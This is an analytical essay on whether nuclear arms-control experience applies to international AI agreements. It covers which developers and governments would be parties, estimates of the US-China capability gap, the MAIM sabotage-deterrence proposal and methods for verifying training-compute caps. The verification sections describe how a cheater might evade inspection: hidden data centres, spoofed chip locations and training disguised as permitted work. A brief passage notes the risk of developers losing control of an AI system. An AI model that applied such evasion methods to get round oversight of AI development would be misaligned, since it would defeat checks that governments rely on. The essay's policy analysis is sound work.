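In September 2016 the five affirmed "our intention never to engage in such an arms race", and China's stockpile has more than doubled since. France was due to host the next conference in 2017, but the five did not hold another until January 2019, in Beijing. They have found it easier to agree on what other countries should do than on limits for themselves. In Beijing they jointly opposed the new Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for everyone, and in their statements they have repeatedly urged North Korea to give up its weapons.

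In January 2022 the leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers declared that nobody could win a nuclear war, and the American, Russian and Chinese presidents repeated the statement in Shenzhen in 2026. After Russia invaded Ukraine, lower-ranking officials continued the talks, meeting in Riyadh, Geneva and Dubai in 2024. Meeting during the war was something of an achievement. According to the Arms Control Association, the French foreign minister, whose country chairs the process, proposed in April 2026 discussing a moratorium on bomb material and, later, "a new security framework". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs again proposed starting with a commitment not to use nuclear weapons first.

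The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members meanwhile met in New York for their 2026 Review Conference, to assess how well the treaty is working. After four weeks, the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final document forward, because he saw no consensus. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and also objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites.

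The 2015 conference had also failed, over a proposed meeting on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, as had the 2022 conference, over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even though they cannot ignore them. But Viet said that Iran was not the only difficulty. *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) reported that delegates had also deleted a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, but still did not agree. The treaty remains in force because it does not depend on the conferences' final documents, but three failures in a row have made the promise of disarmament harder to believe.

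### What has lasted

| Agreement | Parties | Kind of limit | Verification | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 5 | Battleship tonnage in unequal shares | Exchange of ship data, no inspections | In force 1923–1936 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 22, later 30 | Equal ceilings for two blocs | Data exchange and inspections | In force from 1992; Russia suspended 2007, left 2023 |
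| Limited Test Ban | Over 100 | No nuclear tests except underground | Members' own sensors | Since 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | All but four states | No nuclear weapons, except for five members | International inspections of non-nuclear members | Since 1970 |
| Biological weapons ban | Over 180 | Complete ban | None | Since 1975 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | Complete ban | International inspections | Since 1997 |
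| Comprehensive Test Ban | 188 signatories | No nuclear explosions | Sensor network; inspections only once in force | Never in force |
| Ban on producing bomb material | None | No new material for weapons | Undecided | Never negotiated |

The agreements still in force prohibit an activity or a type of weapon, so their members do not have to agree on shares or revise them as some countries grow stronger. They have no expiry date, and one country's departure does not end them for the others. They also required relatively little of the strongest members. The 1963 test ban let the nuclear powers continue testing underground, the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five of them keep their weapons, and governments with nuclear weapons had less use for chemical and biological ones. Not all of the agreements have good verification. The biological weapons ban has survived without any, but the Soviet biological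 weapons programme shows that a treaty can last for decades while a major member breaks it.

The two numerical treaties eventually broke down, but they lasted about as long as those between Washington and Moscow. The naval limits were in force for 13 years, and the European ones for 15 before Russia suspended them. START I and New START each lasted 15 years. This suggests that the number of parties has more effect on whether states can agree on a limit than on how long the limit lasts. But two treaties are very little evidence, and both were unusual. The naval treaty limited ships that took years to build and were impossible to hide, and the European treaty was agreed as the Soviet Union was giving up its hold on eastern Europe. Neither treaty required a government to rely on the limits to protect its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

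## How many parties would an AI agreement have, and how do they differ from nuclear states?

Every treaty described so far was between states. Companies build the most capable AI models, so an agreement on AI could have two parties or more than a dozen, depending on whom it binds.

### Developers, governments and chips

There is no official list of frontier developers, and model rankings change from month to month. In late 2026 the American candidates were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The leading Chinese ones included Moonshot, Alibaba, Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news item from IT之家, lists models from all five in the October rankings of Arena, a website where users choose between answers without knowing which model wrote them. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 16th overall, though Anthropic alone held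 seven of the top ten places.

The list could easily be longer. The 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *China's AI runs on American chips* also names Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, among the main builders of Chinese AI. In November 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) observed that more Chinese companies were reaching their country's frontier. Europe's main candidate, the French company Mistral, has been some way behind. Its Medium 3 model scored 135 in May 2025 on a capability index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, while an OpenAI model released a month earlier scored 147. Britain has a stronger claim through Google DeepMind, whose models Epoch lists as both American and British.

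Authority over these companies is less clear than a list of headquarters suggests. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, count nine positions in the AI supply chain held by companies headquartered in Switzerland, but only one activity on Swiss territory. For Vietnam, they count one position held by companies headquartered there and four activities on its territory. They caution that neither a headquarters nor local activity is enough to show that a government has control.

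Fewer parties own compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of theirs from companies in this group. Of the compute installed since 2022, 72 per cent is located in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

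Manufacturing is even more concentrated. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. China makes its own chips, but Heffernan, in the market commentary *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites an estimate that only 26 per cent of the advanced chips from its main foundry work, against 90 per cent at the Taiwanese company TSMC. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits, does not ship its most advanced machines to China. A limit on chip production would therefore depend on Taiwan and the Netherlands, neither of which has a leading AI developer, and Beijing would not accept Taiwan as a party to a treaty.

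| Who would have to agree | Number | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The American and Chinese governments | 2 | 1 |
| Those two, Britain and France | 4 | 6 |
| The five largest owners of compute | 5 | 10 |
| The ten American and Chinese developers above | 10 | 45 |
| The ten with ByteDance, Tencent and Mistral | 13 | 78 |

### When can two governments stand in for ten companies?

Of the 45 pairs of companies, 20 are in the same country and 25 consist of an American company and a Chinese one. If the American and Chinese governments could each bind their own five companies, domestic law would cover the 20 pairs and an agreement between the two governments would cover the 25. Nuclear arms control worked this way. American negotiators never needed the consent of the companies that built the missiles, because the government was their only customer and decided how many to buy. AI companies, by contrast,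 have millions of customers and decide for themselves what to build.

The reduction depends on governments being willing to use their authority, and as long as they aren't, the companies are left with all 45 relationships. At present some companies are more willing to slow down than their governments are. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had supported some form of slowdown after a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved unpredictably, but that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed ready to follow. Trump had said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

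Open-weight models are harder to control, even for willing governments. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the models. Most leading Chinese companies do this with their best models. Under an agreement, Beijing could forbid the next release, but it could not recall copies already on computers in other countries. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase already run Chinese models on local servers, El Financiero reports. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each and without human help.

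Stealing a model's weights has a similar effect, because the thief does not need the original developer's training facilities. A rival can also learn a good deal without theft through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of a distillation campaign involving 151 million exchanges with its models, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress comes from distillation.

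Companies can also get computing power through other countries. Chinese developers rent it in data centres elsewhere in Asia, although the United States has recently tightened its rules on this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz thinks the discrepancy is consistent with chip smuggling, though trade records alone cannot prove it.

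A developer that wanted to escape its government's rules altogether would need a host country with chips and electricity. That would be hard to find, because the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*. But President Macron has invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool their computing power and reduce their dependence on the two. If they succeed, an agreement between only the United States and China might no longer be enough to restrain developers.

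Governments might also reduce the number of parties by merging their companies' projects, but this could make restraint harder. *Why America Wins*, a 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, says that Google, the American company with the most compute, had only about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, and DeepSeek had barely 1 per cent. What a developer can do depends on the compute in a single project, so a government that combined several companies' chips would simplify negotiations but also have a much more powerful project than any company has now.

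### How far apart are the competitors?

Estimates of China's lag behind the United States in AI range from almost nothing to two years, partly because they measure different things. On Epoch's index, which combines the results of many tests, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

American government testers reached a similar figure. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, an OpenAI model released eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek itself reported, the model looked as good as American ones only two months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which developers cannot easily prepare for.

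Comparisons of scores make the gap look much smaller. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 3 per cent, after DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Gaining a few points could take a developer a week or a year, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

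How Moonshot's Kimi K3 compares with the leading American models depends on the test. It beat them at one kind of programming, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead. Five days later, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tries at the most serious kind of software attack, Kimi K3 never succeeded, while the best American models succeeded in about 20.

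These figures cover only released models. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai probably releases its models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. ChinaTalk would therefore add two months to the American lead, but this is one writer's judgement, and outsiders cannot check it because they cannot test unreleased models.

The gap may now be growing. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index, five points above the previous record. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that tighter limits on chip rental and distillation could put Chinese models as much as nine months behind. It also cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months, but that estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only cyber capabilities. Across all capabilities,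 Epoch reports that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

Trump's figure is the outlier. In September he claimed a lead over China of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", adding that some people said two. He gave no evidence for the claim, which he made while explaining why he did not want to share technology with China. In June his former AI adviser, David Sacks, had put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). For released models, Sacks's range matches the test results much better.

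### Is China where it was in 1985 or where it is now?

China's nuclear stockpile was about 1 per cent the size of the American one in 1985 and is 17 per cent in 2026. China has about 14 per cent as much AI compute as the United States, judging by where chips have gone since 2022. ChinaTalk cites a wider gap between the leading developers, with about 16 times as much compute on the American side, which would put China at 6 per cent. Both compute figures fall between China's nuclear percentages for 1985 and 2026. China is closer to the United States in capability than in compute, since Chinese companies can do roughly what American companies could do less than a year ago.

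The United States could overlook China's arsenal in 1985 because it was preparing for a far larger Soviet one. In AI the United States has no rival larger than China, so China's position is more like that of the Soviet Union in the 1960s, which was behind but still the only competitor that mattered. European and other developers are closer to China's position in 1985.

China might object to an AI freeze because it is behind, as Moscow did when Johnson proposed a missile freeze in 1964. But the United States, which is ahead, has so far been at least as reluctant. Trump said in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," and unlike Johnson he has not offered a freeze.

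The two countries might still find something to trade, as Washington and Moscow did in 1972, because they want somewhat different things from AI. Chan testified to a congressional committee that China is competing in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world, rather than concentrating on the most capable general system. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about building general AI, and an efficient model can be a step towards a more capable one.

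### Does a lead in AI decide the contest?

People who find the nuclear comparison useful usually begin with the stakes. Finke assumes that governments negotiating AI limits would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that premise. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and would rather make society resilient to misuse than try to keep the technology in a few hands. If they are right, rivals in AI development have much less reason to seek a treaty and also less reason to race.

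The most serious objection to the comparison is that nobody knows whether a country behind in AI would have any safeguard comparable to second-strike capability. A system that can do AI research could help build its successor, and a lead of a few months might then grow until nobody could catch up. A government that believed this would have little interest in parity and would be very reluctant to pause.

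So far, though, leads have not grown in this way. Chinese developers have stayed within 14 months of the frontier since 2023 while using a fraction of the compute. And a country that fell behind in AI could still threaten to use its nuclear weapons, unless its rival's AI made missile defences far better or found its submarines.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a substitute for second-strike capability called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the project before it succeeded. It would start with espionage and covert interference and, if necessary, escalate to cyberattacks or even bombing data centres. Knowing this, each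 state would hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think large AI projects are already vulnerable enough for the threat to work. To make deterrence more stable, they advise governments to be clear about the steps of escalation and to build data centres away from cities.

Critics including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, soon questioned the resemblance to nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate for an attack that nobody could overlook. Under MAIM, a government would have to strike first, based on its own judgement of what a rival's project might soon achieve. It can spot a data centre by satellite but not an improvement in an algorithm. Sabotage might delay the project by only a few months, and bombing a nuclear power could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. A state that feared sabotage would also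 have a reason to spread out or hide its computers, which would make any later agreement harder to check.

Defenders can reply that a threat can deter without being certain, and that a data centre is far easier to find than a submarine. This is a good answer while a frontier project needs a few enormous buildings, but it is weaker when there are many projects. If China disabled one American company's data centre, the other four companies could continue. If several states could carry out such an attack secretly, the victim might blame the wrong one, much as Soviet negotiators feared in 1970 that a third country might provoke a war between the superpowers.

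### Danger from one's own system

A stored warhead can have an accident, but it does not act on its own. AI developers worry that a very capable system might, and that they could lose control of it. This risk could make restraint worthwhile even without an agreement. Suppose a company expects to gain 10 units by training a more powerful model and to lose 100 if the model causes a disaster. If it puts the chance of disaster above 10 per cent, the expected loss exceeds the gain, and it should not train the model, regardless of what its rivals do.

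Below that level, the number of developers matters. Suppose each of ten companies has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone. The chance of at least one disaster is about 18 per cent. A company that stops alone lowers it to about 17 per cent and gives up its own gains. If all ten stop, the danger disappears. With only two companies, one could halve the total risk by stopping, from about 4 per cent to 2. So as the number of developers grows, an agreement becomes more valuable and restraint by one developer becomes less effective.

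The danger of losing control of AI has a partial precedent in nuclear weapons. American and Soviet leaders knew that their weapons could destroy their own countries, through accidents or a war that neither wanted, and they went on building them for decades. AI developers also disagree about the probability of losing control, and a company that considers itself more careful than its rivals may conclude that it should develop advanced AI first.

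### Money and copies

AI restraint would hurt companies and customers a good deal more than giving up nuclear warheads does, because warheads aren't sold to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic are seeking valuations of around a trillion dollars, and people in nearly 150 countries use AI. The losses would also be unequal, because China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours.

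Civilian and military uses are much harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty left civilian uses of nuclear technology open to its members, and governments could similarly limit the training of the most powerful new AI models while leaving existing ones in use. But reactor operators use uranium enriched to a few per cent, far below what most bombs require, and inspectors can measure the difference. A single AI model can help one user repair software and another attack it.

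AI models also differ from warheads in that copying one costs almost nothing, whereas each additional warhead needs its own plutonium or uranium. This makes it hard to limit existing models by counting them. Chips are a closer parallel to nuclear materials, because training a better model or running millions of copies still takes a great many chips, which are physical objects that few companies make.

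Copying also means that a pause by the leader may help its rival less in AI than in an arms race, because the rival learns partly from the leader's models. ChinaTalk discusses an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, that the American advantage in compute should by itself give a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers recover about half of that through distillation. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects direct limits on American compute to reduce the lead more, but probably not eliminate it, and concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without waiting for China.

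The argument depends heavily on the 6.5-month estimate, which is based on scarce evidence. It would weaken if Chinese developers relied less on American models than the estimate assumes, or if they obtained many more chips. The argument also makes American secrecy more important, while an agreement with China would require more openness. Holding back finished models also does not stop a company from building better ones in private.

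### Limits that go out of date

New START's negotiators could set a limit of 1,550 warheads in 2010 and expect it to mean much the same ten years later. A fixed limit on AI would become outdated sooner. The computing capacity added worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If that continued for five years, the term of the 1972 missile freeze, the quarterly additions would be almost 100 times as large. Better algorithms and data would also let developers do more with the same compute, so a model trained within the limit could be far more capable at the end of those five years than at the start. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

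Nuclear limits also became outdated, as the 1972 freeze on launchers did when the competition moved to warheads. AI negotiators could try to write adjustments into the agreement from the start, but they would have to agree on them much faster than nuclear negotiators did.

Notice periods for withdrawal would have to be shorter too. The six months' notice in the ABM and INF treaties is almost as long as the average gap between American and Chinese models. Finke recommends four months for a limit on training compute, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

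## Could AI limits be verified across many developers?

An AI agreement would need checks that rivals trusted. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined how states check nuclear agreements and whether similar methods could work for AI. He did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team.

He compared the international inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the American–Soviet and American–Russian limits, and the test bans. In each group, the strongest system in wide use had never, as far as anyone knows, missed a major violation, though weaker systems had. Iraq came close to building a bomb in buildings next to ones inspectors were visiting. The inspectors missed this because their job was to check declared sites, not search for secret ones. Other governments found out after the Gulf War of 1991 and then gave inspectors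 wider powers.

Baker concluded that "qualified optimism" was justified. He looked only at training that uses thousands of specialised chips, and expected the main obstacles to be secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedents. Nuclear states had managed comparable problems, but he thought AI would need two preparations. Researchers would have to find affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could later expand, just as the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones.

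His survey measures detection, which is only part of the problem. New START's inspections ended even though no one had fooled the inspectors. He also admits that the American–Russian systems are largely untested, since neither country is widely thought to have tried to exceed the limits by much. Training an AI model leaves nothing like the traces in dust that let inspectors detect uranium enrichment.

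Some of his assumptions have dated, as his cost estimate shows. Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of all of them. If a violation takes M chips out of a total of N, the sample that has a probability p of including at least one of them is

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. If there are 20 million chips in the world and a violation uses 10,000, inspectors need to check about 4,600 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of checking at least one that was used in the violation. If a violation needs only 32 chips, they need to check 1.4 million a year. One recent proposal would prohibit even training runs that small.

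He also relied on mechanisms built into the chips. Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gave as much attention to devices outside the chip, which governments could add to hardware already in use.

### Checking a cap, step by step

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments might check compliance with a cap on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It assumes that a cheater could be a government with plenty of money and expertise.

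Inspectors would start by locating the chips. New chips are easiest to track from the factory, since few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Wasil and colleagues describe how, under START I, inspectors stayed permanently at certain facilities and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles, so inspectors would also have to compare a factory's reported output with its purchases of materials.

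Inspectors could already visit data centres and count the chips that have been sold. A less intrusive method is timing how long a chip takes to answer servers at known locations. If a server gets an answer within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes the timing method as novel and on-site inspection as established, and suggests that governments could test such methods on exported chips before they need them for an AI agreement. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so chips would need better protection against tampering.

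Governments would then declare their data centres and the serial numbers of the chips inside. Outsiders can't replace these declarations with their own estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts China's share of AI supercomputer performance at 15 per cent. The two figures measure different things, but the difference shows how much such estimates depend on what researchers can see. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has traced the owners of 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, but has identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent of them.

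Inspectors would next visit the declared sites, ask to see chips with randomly chosen serial numbers, and look for undeclared ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such visits as possible today, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest level of auditing would include taking sample chips apart and monitoring continuously for deception. An auditing framework quoted in the paper calls this level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

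Confirming what the chips are doing is harder, because the same chips can train a new model or answer users' questions. One method is for the data centre to log every job and for inspectors to rerun a random selection on computers that both sides trust. If the results match and the log accounts for nearly all the chips' time, too little time is left for a prohibited run. A lower cap on training runs requires a more complete log. For example, a run that takes 32 chips a full year would use only 0.3 per cent of the time available at a site with 10,000 chips, so the log would have to account for at least 99.7 per cent. The computers that both sides trust would also have to be built first.

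Another method restricts the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could let data move freely within groups of 128 chips but allow very little in or out of each group. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. They also describe a secure processor that would sit beside each chip and check its work. In 2024, they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. But a cheater might disguise training as permitted work, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) compares to tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules.

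Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways of checking compliance. The three technical methods are security features in the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect cheaters could get around the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

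Finally, governments would have to watch for undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten use a data centre's size to estimate how visible it is. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of this size |
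| 1,000 | about 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | about 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

In a test, a program that searches satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. This was a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody was trying to hide these data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

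### What changes with many parties

The cost of inspection depends more on the number of data centres than on the number of developers, because many developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent chips from cloud companies. A new developer that rents chips in a data centre already under inspection does not add another site to inspect.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts. Visiting each twice a year would take 670 to 2,650 inspections, fewer than the 2,900 that the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, made in 2019. But if a lower cap forced inspectors to cover sites as small as 0.1 megawatts, they would have 10,000 to 30,000 sites to visit, or 20,000 to 60,000 inspections a year.

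The number of developers matters more when inspectors check what the chips are doing, because each developer has its own code, data and models. Having more parties also makes it harder to tell who broke the agreement. If there are only two, a party that hasn't cheated knows that the other did. Baker points out that a larger agreement has to establish who was responsible, and thinks that records linking each chip to a building, an owner and a host country would probably be enough. But if an American company owned chips in Malaysia and rented them to a Chinese developer, which used them for a prohibited run, the records would also have to identify the customer.

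Rival developers have reason to worry that inspections would expose trade secrets. New START's inspectors could count covered warheads without learning their design, but an AI inspector who copied a model's weights would have the product itself. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a method for verifying the biological weapons ban because it might expose companies' proprietary information. Baker cites a more reassuring record at the IAEA, which by its own account in 1998 had found no substantiated leak of confidential inspection data since 1970.

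Technical methods could reduce the need to trust inspectors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a group of chips, without needing a processor that both sides trust. These records could show that a developer's declaration was complete. Inspectors would still need another way to establish whether the declared work was allowed.

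A common inspectorate would help most at shared data centres. If American, Chinese and European inspectors all visited the same building, its customers would have to worry about three governments seeing their work, and the owner would have to interrupt operations three times. A single agency could visit once and report only whether the site complied. The United States and China would probably still want to check for themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that combines a common technical body with separate American and Chinese verification. An agency would also need help finding undeclared sites, just as the IAEA relies partly on tips from national intelligence services.

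Openness carries risks for the weaker party in AI, as it does for China in nuclear weapons. The United States could use a list of Chinese data centres to choose targets for sabotage, and the list might reveal smuggled chips. The United States would also have more reason than China to ask for such a list. A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would add almost 10 per cent to the computing power that Chinese companies are known to own, but less than 1 per cent to that of the five largest American owners.

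But China could get more computing power by accepting inspection than by refusing it, an incentive that nuclear inspections never offered. The United States restricts chip exports to China partly because it cannot tell how buyers will use the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on use could replace some of these bans. China would gain only if Washington then lifted those bans as agreed.

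### How much training could escape a cap?

Even if the largest owners of compute joined an agreement, a great deal of compute would remain in other hands. In its latest complete estimates of ownership, Epoch AI found that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the five largest owners, all American, held 71 per cent of the total.

An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. At half that rate, it performs about 3.2 × 10²² in a year. The caps in four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A run at the lowest cap would therefore take about 32 H100s running for a year, and a run at the highest would take about 32,000.

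| Who has joined | H100-equivalents left outside | Possible runs a year at 10²⁴ | Possible runs a year at 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five largest owners | 5.8 million | 180,000 | 180 |
| Those five and all Chinese owners | 4.8 million | 150,000 | 150 |
| All Chinese owners and every other owner that Epoch tracks by name | 3.4 million | 110,000 | 110 |
| Everyone, but with one hidden site | 100,000 | 3,200 | 3 |

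These are upper limits, because they assume that every chip outside the agreement is used only for training and that owners can connect their chips as needed. If only 1 per cent of the chips in the first row trained new models, they could still complete 1,800 runs a year at the lower cap, but only about two at the higher one. Epoch's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with the 5.8 million outside the agreement in the first row.

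Adding China to an agreement among the five American companies would reduce the uncovered compute by only a sixth, but it would bring in most of their foreign rivals. The share of compute that an agreement covers is therefore a poor measure of how well it works. With a million H100-equivalents, Chinese developers could do about 30 training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP a year, and they have the expertise to do so.

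The totals are already out of date. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, a tenth of the total sold by the end of 2025.

As algorithms improve, the cap also has to fall. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ operations when the agreement starts, and that this requirement falls by two-thirds each year.

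| Years after the start | Operations needed | H100-equivalents needed for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 11,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,200 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 130 |

To keep the capability out of reach, the cap would have to stay below the figures in the middle column. At first, a violator would need a site that satellites can probably spot. After a year, the site would be close to the limit of what satellites can detect, and after five years the hardware would fit in a couple of shipping containers. Even if the requirement only halved each year, a violator would need just 1,000 H100-equivalents after five years.

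Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who think that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, would start by strictly capping training runs at 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach the cap, so the chip rule helps enforce it. But their draft agreement also requires approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² operations. Sixteen unmonitored chips could exceed that in about a week, and inspectors would have no reliable way of noticing.

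### Can software progress escape the inspectors?

Critics can argue that chips are the wrong thing to monitor. A small team using chips that no agreement covers might discover a more efficient way to train models, and once it published the method, everyone could do more with the chips they had. Developers can also improve an existing model with much less compute than it took to create. Scher and Thiergart add that a government could avoid building a single conspicuous data centre, because it might be able to train one large model over the internet across many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

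Governments could lower the cap as algorithms improved, but more people would then be able to break it, and inspectors would have to look for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Tracking new chips from the factory would stay effective longer, because inspectors follow each chip separately, regardless of how many a violation takes. This favors starting early, because if governments began tracking chips while a violation still took tens of thousands of them, fewer untracked chips would be in circulation by the time a few hundred were enough.

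Large amounts of compute also remain valuable after someone discovers a new method, because the discoverer can usually do more with 100,000 chips than with 100. Limits on large sites would therefore still restrain the biggest projects, though they would not stop a small group from reaching a capability that had once required a large group. Baker concedes that chip-based checks cannot deal with every important risk from AI, but he concentrates on chips because algorithms and data are harder to track.

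Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted an agreement that would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes how inspectors might enforce such a ban at known organisations, for example by checking that chips only run existing models and by reviewing developers' training data. If the rules limited training on AI-written text, inspectors could test the data for it. But the paper acknowledges that it may be difficult to define which improvements in data to prohibit.

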